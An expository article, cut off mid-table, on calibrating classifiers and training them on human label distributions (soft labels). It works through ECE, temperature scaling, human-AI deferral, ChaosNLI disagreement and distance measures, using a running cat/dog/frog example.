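# Training classifiers to share human uncertainty, and the effect on decisions people and machines make together

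## Classifier confidence and the ways people and classifiers share decisions

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, skin lesions into benign and malignant, or photographs into cats, dogs and frogs. Most classifiers for images and text are neural networks, which learn the task from examples that people have labelled. They give every class a probability, and hospitals, online platforms and others that divide work between people and machines can use these probabilities to decide which cases a person should see. Much research has tried to make the probabilities match how often the classifier is right. A smaller body of work tries to make them match how unsure people are about the same input, in the hope that such a classifier will work better with people.

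In an invented example, 60% of people who look at a small, badly blurred photo label it a cat, 30% a dog and 10% a frog. These shares are the photo's human label distribution. Model A matches them exactly, giving the three classes probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, while Model B gives 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. Both models classify the photo as a cat. Which model would better help a person decide what the photo shows?

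### From scores to confidence

A network first computes one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any number. A function called the softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The exponentials are always positive, and dividing by their sum makes the results add up to one. Logits of about 4.55, 1.39 and 0 would produce model B's figures, since their exponentials are roughly 95, 4 and 1. Taking exponentials is what turns a modest lead in the logits into a very large lead in probability.

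The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability. Model A's confidence is 0.60 and model B's is 0.95. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, regardless of confidence. Both models give the same answer for this photo, so either both are right or both are wrong.

Calibration to outcomes connects the two quantities. A classifier is calibrated in this sense if, among the answers it gives with confidence *p*, a share *p* are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example, in which 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so the blurred photo alone cannot show which model is calibrated. Suppose people split in the same way on 1,000 photos, and each model treats all of them as it treats this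 one. If 950 of them really show cats, model B is calibrated on these photos and model A's confidence is far too low. If only 600 do, model A is calibrated and model B's confidence is far too high. The human split is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which model is calibrated.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the answers:

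$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here is the sum for 100 invented answers in three bins.

| Confidence range | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 60 | 0.95 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

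The ECE is 0.07. Merging the two lower bins gives one bin of 40 answers, with an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.60. The ECE drops to 0.05, although no answer has changed, because the classifier was overconfident in one of the merged bins and underconfident in the other, and the two errors partly cancel. This dependence on the bins is a known defect. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds that the binned estimate is biased and tends to overstate the true error.

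A classifier can also have a low ECE even if its confidence is no help in telling a clear photo from a blurred one. The classifier in the table is right 78 times in 100, so its ECE would be zero if it gave every answer a confidence of 0.78. ECE takes only the top class into account, so if that class gets 60%, the ECE is the same whether the remaining 40% goes to dog or to frog. For this reason, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, consider ECE unsuited to tasks on which people disagree.

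### Where confidence comes from, and how engineers correct it

Training adjusts a network to lower a loss, a number that measures how bad its outputs are. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. When the training target is a hard label, which puts all the probability on one class, the cross-entropy for an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to that class. If the blurred photo is labelled "cat", model A's loss is 0.51 and model B's is 0.05. If the label is "dog", model A's loss is 1.20 and model B's is 3.22, because model B was more confident in the wrong class. Averaged over many cases, cross-entropy is lowest when the classifier's probabilities equal the true ones, which suggests that training on it should produce calibrated confidence. However, large networks trained this way have often been poorly calibrated. Guo and colleagues' explanation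 is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence, and the excess confidence carries over to new inputs.

Temperature scaling corrects a classifier's confidence after training. It divides every logit by a single positive number, the temperature *T*, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. Neither changes the order of the classes, so the answers and accuracy stay the same. Engineers choose *T* by minimising cross-entropy on a fresh set of labelled examples. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) state in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never alters an answer, and that it is the most popular method both for calibrating classifiers and for controlling the randomness of language models.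 They also warn that if the classifier makes no mistakes on the fresh set, which can happen by luck when the set is too small, the best-fitting temperature is zero, making the classifier completely certain of every answer.

Temperature scaling is a small change that can greatly reduce ECE. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, it cut the ECE of one 110-layer network that Guo and colleagues tested from 16.5% to 1.3%. They also found that modern networks are overconfident, but *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer image models tend to be underconfident on images like those they trained on. Temperature scaling helped on these images too, reducing the ECE of one model, ConvNeXt, from 9.4% to 1.6%. On heavily corrupted images, it sometimes made calibration worse, as it did for another model, EVA.

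A single temperature cannot adjust confidence on only the photos that people find hard. A temperature of 3.45 would lower model B's confidence on the blurred photo to the human figure of 0.60, but the other two classes would then get 0.24 and 0.16, compared with 0.30 and 0.10 for people. The same temperature would also apply to every other photo, so confidence on a perfectly clear photo of a cat, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.008 and 0.002, would fall to 0.71.

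### Three ways to share a decision

People and classifiers can divide a decision in many ways. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) traces most of them to three arrangements.

Most commonly, a person sees the machine's advice and then makes the decision. A radiologist might read a scan alongside a vision model's output. In the running example, someone looks at the blurred photo next to "cat, 95%" or "cat, 60%" and then decides for themselves what it shows.

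Alternatively, the person and the classifier both answer, and a formula combines their answers. Astronomers have found supernovae by combining volunteers' classifications with those of a neural network. All of the classifier's probabilities matter here, not only the highest. If a person looks at the blurred photo and answers "dog", the combined answer has a fair chance of being "dog" with model A, which gives dog a probability of 0.30, but very little chance with model B, which gives it 0.04.

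The remaining arrangement is deferral, in which either the machine or a person decides each case alone. A component called the rejector chooses which. Online platforms commonly moderate content this way. A model removes plainly prohibited posts, and people judge the ambiguous ones, where context and common sense matter more.

Like Nalisnick and colleagues, *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) has categories for human oversight of machine predictions and for deferral. In place of their merging formula, it has "learning together", in which person and machine correct each other's reasoning over several rounds.

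All these schemes are meant to achieve complementarity, meaning that person and machine together do better than either alone. A more accurate machine does not guarantee this. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a user study by Gagan Bansal and others in which improving the model made the team perform worse. So the question about models A and B is not the same as asking which is the better classifier.

The simplest rejector defers whenever the classifier's confidence is below a threshold *t*. With *t* at 0.8, model A passes the blurred photo to a person, while model B labels it a cat without anyone looking. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) trace the idea that a classifier may abstain back to at least 1970. They distinguish two reasons to abstain. An input may be unlike anything in the training data, or it may lie where the classifier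 cannot recover the right answer, for instance because the classes overlap. The blurred photo is a case of overlap, and more training photos would not restore its missing detail. Hendrickx and colleagues also warn that a rejector that relies on the classifier's output can only be as good as the confidence measure it uses.

How much a threshold improves decisions depends on the person who reviews the cases it refers. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, analyse yes-or-no decisions in which a person reviews every case whose probability falls between two cut-offs. They assume that the probabilities are calibrated and that reviewers never err. Under those assumptions, reviewing a case with probability *p* of "yes" prevents min(*p*, 1 − *p*) errors on average, so an organisation that can review only a limited number of cases,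 and wants as many correct decisions as possible, should review those with *p* nearest to 0.5. By the same reasoning, reviewing the blurred photo would prevent an average of 0.40 errors by model A's figures and 0.05 by model B's. Real reviewers do err, so a more careful rule compares the person's chance of being right with the machine's.

### The proposal to make classifiers unsure where people are

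In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues at Princeton proposed training image classifiers on the whole distribution of human labels instead of only the most common one. They collected 511,400 judgements on 10,000 small photographs, about 50 for each, and used each photograph's label shares as soft labels, training targets that spread probability over several classes. A classifier that learned these targets perfectly would behave like model A.

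With ordinary training, a classifier's uncertainty only partly tracks human disagreement. On image benchmarks with several human labels per picture, *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.24 to 0.55 between a single model's uncertainty and the disagreement among people. A reviewer who relied on such a model to find the contested pictures would miss many of them.

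Part of the proposal's appeal is that a classifier's confidence would show how ambiguous a case is. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that a classifier that reports 60% on a contested case is more useful than one that falsely reports 100%. They also argue that where annotators legitimately disagree, there is no single right answer, and the distribution of their labels is the correct target. That is persuasive for judging whether an email is polite, one of the tasks they test. It is less obviously true of the blurry animal photo, because the camera was pointing at a particular animal, and the disagreement may come more from the blur and the limits of human eyesight than from the animal.

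Supporters also expect more reasonable errors. Peterson and colleagues point out that a network that mistakes a dog for a cat has arguably learned more than one that mistakes it for a truck, though accuracy counts both errors equally. Human labels reflect this difference, since people who misjudge a blurred dog seldom choose "truck". In their experiments, networks that learned from soft labels were far less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

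Guo and colleagues wanted a diagnostic network to pass control to doctors when its confidence is low. If low confidence coincided with human disagreement, doctors would receive the cases that most deserve discussion. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018) showed that a model can learn to identify patients on whom doctors are likely to disagree, and who would therefore benefit most from a second opinion. However, a model that predicted the disagreement directly worked better than one that derived it from a classifier's probabilities. The result does not quite support model A, because a hospital could keep a confident classifier and add a separate detector of contested cases.

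The result also depends on who receives the case. A second specialist may notice what the first one missed. But if model A hands the blurred photo to someone from the same crowd that produced the 60/30/10 split, that person will answer "dog" or "frog" four times in ten. Model B would have classified the photo correctly without a handover if it shows a cat, but if it shows a dog, nobody would have checked model B's wrong answer.

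## What human confusion is and what it means to match it

The 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% frog split over the blurred photo may have arisen because everyone was sure but many were wrong, because everyone was guessing, or because a few people pressed the wrong button. A label records only the class a person chose, so a classifier that learns to reproduce the split reproduces the combined effects of all these causes. Whether that is desirable depends on which of them produced the split.

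### Error, disagreement and doubt

Human confusion can mean error, disagreement or doubt. A person makes an error when their answer differs from a truth that someone can establish independently. People disagree when they give the same item different labels. Doubt is one person's uncertainty, and someone may be only 60% sure of an answer that everybody else gives too. Any of the three can occur without the others, but they often occur together and so are easy to conflate.

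People can be wrong without disagreeing or feeling any doubt. Suppose a photo shows a dog, and all 50 people who see it label it a cat without hesitating. The human label distribution then puts all its probability on "cat", and a classifier that matches it is certain and wrong. Fifty more labels from the same crowd would not reveal the mistake. The photo even counts as an easy case, because people agree on the label.

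A possible tumour is either malignant or benign, but a scan may not show which. Suppose seven of ten radiologists call a scan malignant, most of them with some hesitation, and a biopsy later finds that the growth is benign. The seven were wrong, but their doubt was reasonable given what they could see. Gala's lecture slides, *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, give biopsy as an example of a reference label that is costly or intrusive to obtain. They also cite a dermatologist's check of 504 skin photos, which found that 3.4% were mislabelled and another 19.2% were only potentially diagnostic, meaning that a diagnosis would have required further tests. In that sample, photos that left the diagnosis uncertain were more than five times as common as labelling errors.

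Some disagreements can't be resolved by a test like the biopsy, because there is no single right answer to find. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a statement is definitely correct given a short text (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). One text describes a person gliding at sunrise under a huge parachute, and the statement is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". Of 100 people, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. "Falling to safety" can mean coming down safely, which fits the text, or escaping danger, which the text doesn't mention. Both readings are defensible, and someone who notices only one may feel no doubt.

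A careless click makes people appear to disagree when they don't. If two people both see a cat but one hits "dog" by mistake, the data contain two different labels, although neither person was unsure.

Vote counts can also hide the doubt of individual annotators. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, the source of the parachute labels, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) told annotators to choose the best category even if they felt uncertain. If 100 people each think "cat" is 60% likely and "dog" 40%, and all follow that instruction, the vote is 100 to 0. To record doubt, researchers have to ask people about it or infer it from behaviour such as response time, and neither gives a clean measurement. In a study that Gala describes, more than 100 people marked objects in murky underwater images. Their stated confidence was noisy and depended heavily on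 what they already knew.

### What 6, 50 and 100 labels can show

In most of this research, "human uncertainty" therefore means disagreement, as the human label distribution records it. Nobody observes that distribution directly, only a sample of labels from it. If a share $p$ of a population would choose a class, the share among $n$ independent labels typically misses $p$ by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

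which is the standard error. Suppose that the blurred photo's population shares really are 60%, 30% and 10%. Samples of three sizes would then behave as follows.

| Labels | Standard error of the cat share | Chance that nobody answers "frog" | Chance that "cat" does not win outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 points | 53% | 30% |
| 50 | 7 points | 0.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 5 points | below 0.01% | below 0.1% |

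Six labels are too few to tell us much about the distribution for any one item, yet most language benchmarks have only three to five per item. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) reports that range. Peterson and colleagues' photographs have about 50 labels each. Going from 50 to 100 would reduce the standard error only modestly, since halving it takes four times as many labels.

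Nie and colleagues collected 100 labels for each of the 4,645 items in ChaosNLI, which has become the standard test bed for this subject. Two thirds of the items come from SNLI and MNLI, older inference datasets with five labels per item. From these, they chose items on which only three of the five labels agreed. With 100 labels, the majority answer changed on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. One of these items describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones. Three of the five original annotators accepted that she is listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new labels were "neutral".

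Such reversals are less alarming than they look. If 7% of people would accept the statement about the music, the chance that at least three of five would accept it is only about 3 in 1,000. But the selected items came from roughly 10,000 in each dataset, and a set chosen for its close splits will include flukes like this one. The items whose majority changed make up about 4% of the full SNLI set and 5% of the full MNLI set.

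Even 100 labels per item are not always enough to establish the most common answer. Nie and colleagues had a separate group of people give 100 labels to each of 200 items from each part of the dataset. The new majority matched the old one on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items, so the most common answer depended on who was asked for about one in seven of the contested MNLI items.

Collecting more labels reduces the chance variation in a sample, but not the share of careless clicks. If 5% of clicks are slips, about 50 of every thousand labels will be slips. For ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues could not screen out annotators who often disagreed with the majority, because they wanted to measure disagreement. Instead, they tested annotators on items where more than 95% of 50 earlier labels agreed. Newcomers had to answer five of these correctly and then get at least 75% right in a training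 round. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden check. Annotators' accuracy on the agreed items settled at around 92%. Some items in ChaosNLI got all 100 votes for one class, but a 95 to 5 split is weak evidence that 5% of people hold a different view.

The distribution also depends on which people voted. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that one set of votes may mix several groups, and that the overall shares may then represent none of them. For example, a 50/50 split could come from two groups that each unanimously chose a different label.

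Collecting 100 labels per item is expensive, so *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2024) proposes asking two or three people for a number instead, such as the probability that the statement is true. On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, four trained models and a random baseline ranked in the same order whether they were compared with these numbers or with the 100 votes. The numbers lose some detail, because a middling one could reflect a statement that is plainly neutral or one that splits people between entailment and contradiction, although Jiang and colleagues found that the second kind is rare.

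### Calibration to human labels, and how to measure it

Baan and colleagues propose that a classifier matches people on an item $x$ if, for every class $c$,

$$\Pr(Y = c \mid X = x) = f_c(x)$$

The left side is the probability that a person from the population gives $x$ the label $c$, and the right side is the probability that the classifier gives to $c$. This condition is calibration to human labels. Unlike calibration to outcomes, it applies to each item separately, so too much confidence on one photo cannot make up for too little on another.

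Real classifiers never meet the condition exactly, so Baan and colleagues define three measures of how far they miss it. The simplest compares entropy, a number for how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches about 1.10 when three classes share it equally. The entropy calibration error of an item is the classifier's entropy minus that of the human labels. A negative value means that the classifier is more decisive than people are. The ranking score is the share of items for which the classifier puts all the classes in the same order as people do. The distribution calibration error, which Baan and colleagues consider the strictest of the three, is the total variation distance between the classifier's probabilities $f_c$ and the observed human shares $\bar\pi_c$:

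$$\text{DistCE}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c} \bigl|f_c(x) - \bar\pi_c(x)\bigr|$$

It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the amount of probability that would have to move from one class to another to make the two distributions the same. Many other studies use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\text{KL}(\bar\pi \,\|\, f) = \sum_{c} \bar\pi_c \ln \frac{\bar\pi_c}{f_c}$$

This is also zero for a perfect match, but it has no upper limit and grows quickly when the classifier gives almost no probability to a class that people choose.

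For the blurred photo, model B's distance from people is half of 0.35 + 0.26 + 0.09, which is 0.35. The table below gives all four measures for models A and B, for model B after temperature scaling, and for a version of model A with cat and dog swapped.

| Classifier | Cat, dog, frog | Entropy gap | Same order as people | Total variation distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
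| Model B | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | −0.67 | yes | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Model B, temperature 3.45 | 0.60, 0.24, 0.16 | +0.04 | yes | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Model A, cat and dog swapped | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0 | no | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Models A and B rank the labels in the same order, and model A and its swapped version have the same entropy, so neither measure alone distinguishes all three. A classifier can also be close to the human label distribution without agreeing with most people. The swapped version answers "dog", against the majority, but it is closer to that distribution than model B is by both total variation distance and KL divergence.

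How many labels researchers need depends on which of these measures they care about. Small samples make people look more unanimous than they are, because they often miss rare answers. The photo's true entropy is 0.90, but samples of six labels would average 0.71 and samples of 50 would average 0.88. Kohli found a related effect in classifiers trained on different numbers of ChaosNLI labels per item. About 10 labels gave 87% to 95% of the available improvement in KL divergence. The correlation between the classifier's entropy and people's entropy, which shows whether the classifier has learned which items are contested, needed 20 to 50 labels. Kohli's explanation is that KL divergence depends mainly on the probability of the majority class, which a few labels estimate well, while entropy also depends on the rarer answers. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which studies polarised opinions among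 annotators, also reports little gain in reliability beyond about 20 labels per item.

### The oracle that fails the calibration test

Baan and colleagues introduced their measures as a replacement for expected calibration error on tasks where people disagree. Their argument runs as follows.

1. On some tasks, people disagree for good reasons, so the right description of an item is a distribution over labels and not a single label.
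2. A classifier that gives exactly this distribution for every item should get a perfect score from any sound measure of calibration.
3. Researchers usually compute ECE by counting an answer as correct when it matches the majority label. The perfect classifier's top class always is the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%.
4. Wherever people disagree, its confidence is below 100%.
5. ECE therefore counts the perfect classifier as miscalibrated, and the classifier could improve its score only by becoming surer than people are.

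To show the size of the effect, Baan and colleagues built such a classifier, which they call an oracle, by copying the votes for the SNLI items in ChaosNLI. They compared it with RoBERTa, a language model they trained on ordinary SNLI labels.

| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
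| Ranking score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average size of the entropy gap | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Average total variation distance | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

Since the oracle is always right by this standard, its ECE is one minus its average confidence. The majority label must therefore have received about 75% of the votes on average. The oracle has the worst ECE of the three classifiers, although it is the best on every other measure in the table.

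Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE by almost four fifths but barely brought its predictions closer to people's judgments. On single items, Baan and colleagues found fewer very large mismatches after scaling, but also fewer near-perfect matches. Near-perfect matches can be lost because scaling also lowers the classifier's confidence on items people agree about. If everyone agrees that the clear photo shows a cat, a temperature of 3.45 increases the distance between the classifier and people from 0.01 to 0.29. The comparison favored temperature scaling, because Baan and colleagues chose the temperature using the test items.

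To see how small the distances could realistically get, they also built two artificial classifiers, each from a random 20 of the 100 votes per item, and compared the spread of errors across items. The two spreads were almost identical, with a KL divergence of 0.004. RoBERTa's divergence from the same standard was 0.69 before temperature scaling and 0.61 after it, so sampling error in the votes explains very little of its mismatch with people.

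A defender of ECE can accept steps 3 to 5, which are arithmetic, and blame the majority label instead. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) keeps ECE but replaces each item's majority label with one drawn at random from the human label distribution, and averages the result over 100 draws. For the blurred photo, the drawn label is "cat" 60% of the time, so model A's confidence of 0.60 is exactly right and the oracle's problem disappears.

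Temperature scaling can improve a model's calibration against majority labels while worsening it against labels drawn at random from the full label distribution. In a synthetic example, Tao and colleagues generated three clusters of points, one of them ambiguous with a 70/30 split, and trained a small network on the majority labels. Temperature scaling, also fitted to majority labels, lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%. It raised the ECE against drawn labels from 6.26% to 9.64%, because the network became overconfident on the ambiguous points. On ChaosNLI, a version of RoBERTa had an ECE against drawn labels of 10.6% after ordinary temperature scaling. Fitting the temperature to the full human label distribution instead reduced this to 3.2%.

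Baan and colleagues' argument supports a narrower conclusion than their paper's title suggests. It shows that the majority label is a bad standard for judging confidence on items people disagree about, but researchers can still measure calibration against a better one. Like the original ECE, the repaired version can give a good score to a classifier that assigns every item the same confidence, so detecting that failure requires an item-by-item measure.

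### When there is a truth apart from the votes

The argument depends on its opening premise that the distribution of labels is itself the right answer. That is plausible for the parachute sentence but much less so for the tumour or the animal photo, where a classifier that matches the votes can be miscalibrated in the ordinary sense.

Suppose ten people answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely beforehand, and each person is independently right 70% of the time. If they split seven to three, the three minority votes cancel three of the majority votes, leaving four. Each of those four multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 0.7/0.3, so the odds are $(0.7/0.3)^4$, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. A classifier that copies the vote share gives the majority answer a probability of 70%, which is far too low.

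In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in real votes. They took 39 datasets with several human labels per item, treated the vote shares as confidence and compared them with reference labels. The shares were underconfident, with an average ECE of 12.0%. Singer and colleagues also prove that, as a crowd grows, its vote shares become calibrated only if its average member is almost always right. If each person is right 70% of the time, about 70% of a huge crowd will choose the correct answer every time. The majority answer is then practically certain to be correct, but its vote share stays at about 70%.

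The proof assumes that people err independently once the true answer is fixed, which Singer and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. On the blurred photo, the same smudge may mislead many people. Shared mistakes like this make vote shares overconfident rather than underconfident, and the effect is most extreme when everyone makes the same mistake. The shares in these 39 datasets were underconfident on average, which suggests that shared mistakes were not the main problem there. They could still be the main problem in a particular set of blurry photos or difficult scans.

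One of the 39 datasets, RTE, has 800 pairs of texts and hypotheses, and its annotators judged whether the hypothesis follows from the text. This is nearly the same task as in ChaosNLI, but each RTE pair has a reference label. The vote shares had an ECE of 16.9% when measured against those labels. The same kind of split in human votes can therefore count as the truth in one dataset and as an underconfident estimate of the truth in another, depending on whether the people who built the dataset recognise a right answer. A classifier cannot work out from the votes whether they do.

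In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) explicitly distinguished the two uses. If a classifier gives every answer the same probability, all the answers may be defensible, or the classifier may be untrustworthy on that item. They argue that both kinds of information matter, and that expecting a single distribution to carry both is limiting. They prefer to let the classifier's probabilities represent the variation among people and to add something else, such as a separate module that predicts errors, to show when the classifier is likely to be wrong. Raghu and colleagues' system for second opinions also kept the two kinds of information apart, but it used the separate model to predict disagreement among doctors.

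### A flaw in the distance measure

Baan and colleagues say that one advantage of their distance measure is that it is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule grades a predicted probability against the outcome. It is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report gets a worse expected score. The measure is not proper when each item has only one label.

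Suppose 70% of people would answer "cat" and 30% "dog", and one annotator labels the photo. A classifier gives "cat" a probability of $q$. If the annotator answers "cat", the observed shares are 1 and 0 and the distance is $1 - q$. If the annotator answers "dog", the distance is $q$. The expected distance is

$$0.7(1 - q) + 0.3q = 0.7 - 0.4q$$

which falls steadily as $q$ rises. It is 0.42 for the true probability of 0.7 and only 0.30 for a report of 1. The best strategy is to claim certainty, which is exactly the behaviour that Baan and colleagues criticise ECE for rewarding.

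Two common alternatives, the Brier score and the log loss, do not have this flaw. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the label, and the log loss is the cross-entropy used in training. Tao and colleagues note that both are strictly proper. In the example, the expected Brier score is lowest, at 0.42, when the reported probability is 0.7, and rises to 0.60 when the reported probability is 1.

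The flaw shrinks as the number of labels grows. With two classes, the expected distance is smallest when the classifier reports the median of the shares that a sample could show, which is 0.8 for five labels and 0.7 for 100. Baan and colleagues correctly note in their appendix that the distance is zero only when the two distributions are identical. This property is enough for comparing classifiers on ChaosNLI, where the shares are known fairly well. But it is weaker than being a proper scoring rule, and the difference matters when training or grading a classifier with only a few labels per item.

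### Doubting like people and being calibrated

If likeness to people and calibration to outcomes are different properties, researchers should measure them separately. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, measured both in 30 open language models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Half were base models, and half were versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions. Moore and colleagues use "uncertainty alignment" to mean the correlation between a model's uncertainty and human uncertainty. This differs from human-aligned confidence, which is a condition on how the chance of an outcome changes as the person's and the machine's confidence in it rise.

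The models answered questions from four datasets. MMLU, a standard knowledge test, had no data on human uncertainty and served as a baseline for calibration. The others were ProtoQA, with 8,724 survey questions about opinions and preferences; CamChoice, with 504 reading-comprehension questions; and 421 general knowledge questions that Jennifer Coane and Sharda Umanath had given to older adults. For these three, Moore and colleagues measured disagreement by the entropy of people's answers. For the general knowledge questions, they also used average response times to measure individual doubt, assuming that people take longer when they are unsure. They computed the models' uncertainty in many ways from next-word probabilities, for instance as the entropy over the answer letters A to D.

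The models' uncertainty resembled people's more closely on some types of question than on others. On the multiple-choice version of the general knowledge questions, it had a weak to moderate positive correlation with people's disagreement. The best measure for Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, had a correlation of 0.32, which is within the range that *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* found for image classifiers. The correlations were very weak on the opinion questions, and on the reading questions they appeared in only some models. Larger models were no more similar to people than smaller ones.

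On the multiple-choice general knowledge questions, every model had a calibration error of about 0.1 or less by at least one measure of uncertainty. When the models had to answer the same questions in their own words, their calibration to outcomes remained strong, but the correlation between their uncertainty and human response times almost vanished. A model's uncertainty can evidently predict its own errors without tracking where people hesitate. The two properties are still somewhat related, since instruction training tended to make both worse on the multiple-choice questions.

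Moore and colleagues also estimated how well calibrated the people were, by treating low disagreement or a fast response as high confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.23 using disagreement and 0.21 using response time. For answers in people's own words, it was 0.45. They conclude that the models tended to be better calibrated than the people. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people, because their figure averages the gap on each question, while the models' figure comes from groups of answers in which opposite errors can cancel. It also infers confidence from response time instead of asking people to state it. Still, these results give little reason to think that copying human doubt would improve a model's calibration on factual questions.

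The language models' internal activity matched human uncertainty more closely than their outputs did. Moore and colleagues recorded the activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers, at the last word of each question. For each layer, they fitted linear regressions to predict two measures of human uncertainty, disagreement between people and response time, and tested them on questions not used in the fitting. For Gemma 2, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with people's disagreement, almost twice the best correlation from the outputs. Part of this gap is expected, because the regression learned from human data and the output measures did not. Disagreement was easier to predict than response time in nearly every model. Predictions of disagreement also improved in the deeper layers, while predictions of response time changed little.

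## How a classifier is trained to share human uncertainty

The most direct way to make a classifier unsure where people are unsure is to change the targets it learns from. Soft-label training replaces the hard label "cat", which the blurred photo has in ordinary training, with the whole 60/30/10 split. The rest of the procedure can stay the same.

### Soft-label training step by step

1. Several people label every item in the training set.
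2. For each item, the researchers divide the number of labels for each class by the total. This gives the human shares $\bar\pi_1, \dots, \bar\pi_K$.
3. The network computes its own probabilities for the item, $f_1, \dots, f_K$.
4. The loss measures how badly these probabilities fit the human shares.
5. The training program changes the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, to lower the loss, and moves on to other items. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and training usually takes dozens or hundreds of them.

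The loss is still cross-entropy, but now with a term for every class that somebody chose:

$$L = -\sum_{k} \bar\pi_k \ln f_k$$

If everyone agrees, one share is 1 and the others are 0, so the formula reduces to the ordinary loss for a hard label. For the blurred photo, the loss is 0.90 for model A and 1.46 for model B. As Singh and colleagues note, this cross-entropy is the entropy of the human shares plus the KL divergence between the shares and the classifier's probabilities. Training cannot change the entropy, which is 0.90 here, so it can lower the loss only by reducing the divergence. The loss is lowest when the classifier's probabilities equal the shares.

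Singh and colleagues also explain why they don't use the divergence in the opposite direction, $\text{KL}(f \,\|\, \bar\pi)$, but their explanation contains a mistake. For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they write that the reversed divergence is lowest when the classifier gives the first class 100%, but it is 0.51 there and zero when the classifier copies the shares exactly. The direction matters only when a network can't copy the shares exactly. Cross-entropy then penalises giving almost no probability to a class that people chose much more heavily than the reversed divergence does.

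The gradient shows what training does to model B. It gives the rate at which the loss changes as each logit changes. By the definition of the softmax, $\ln f_k = z_k - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Putting this into the loss, and using the fact that the human shares add up to one, gives

$$L = -\sum_k \bar\pi_k z_k + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = f_k - \bar\pi_k$$

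So the gradient is simply the prediction minus the target.

| | Cat | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B's probabilities | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Hard label "cat" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient with the hard label | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Human shares | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Gradient with the human shares | 0.35 | −0.26 | −0.09 |

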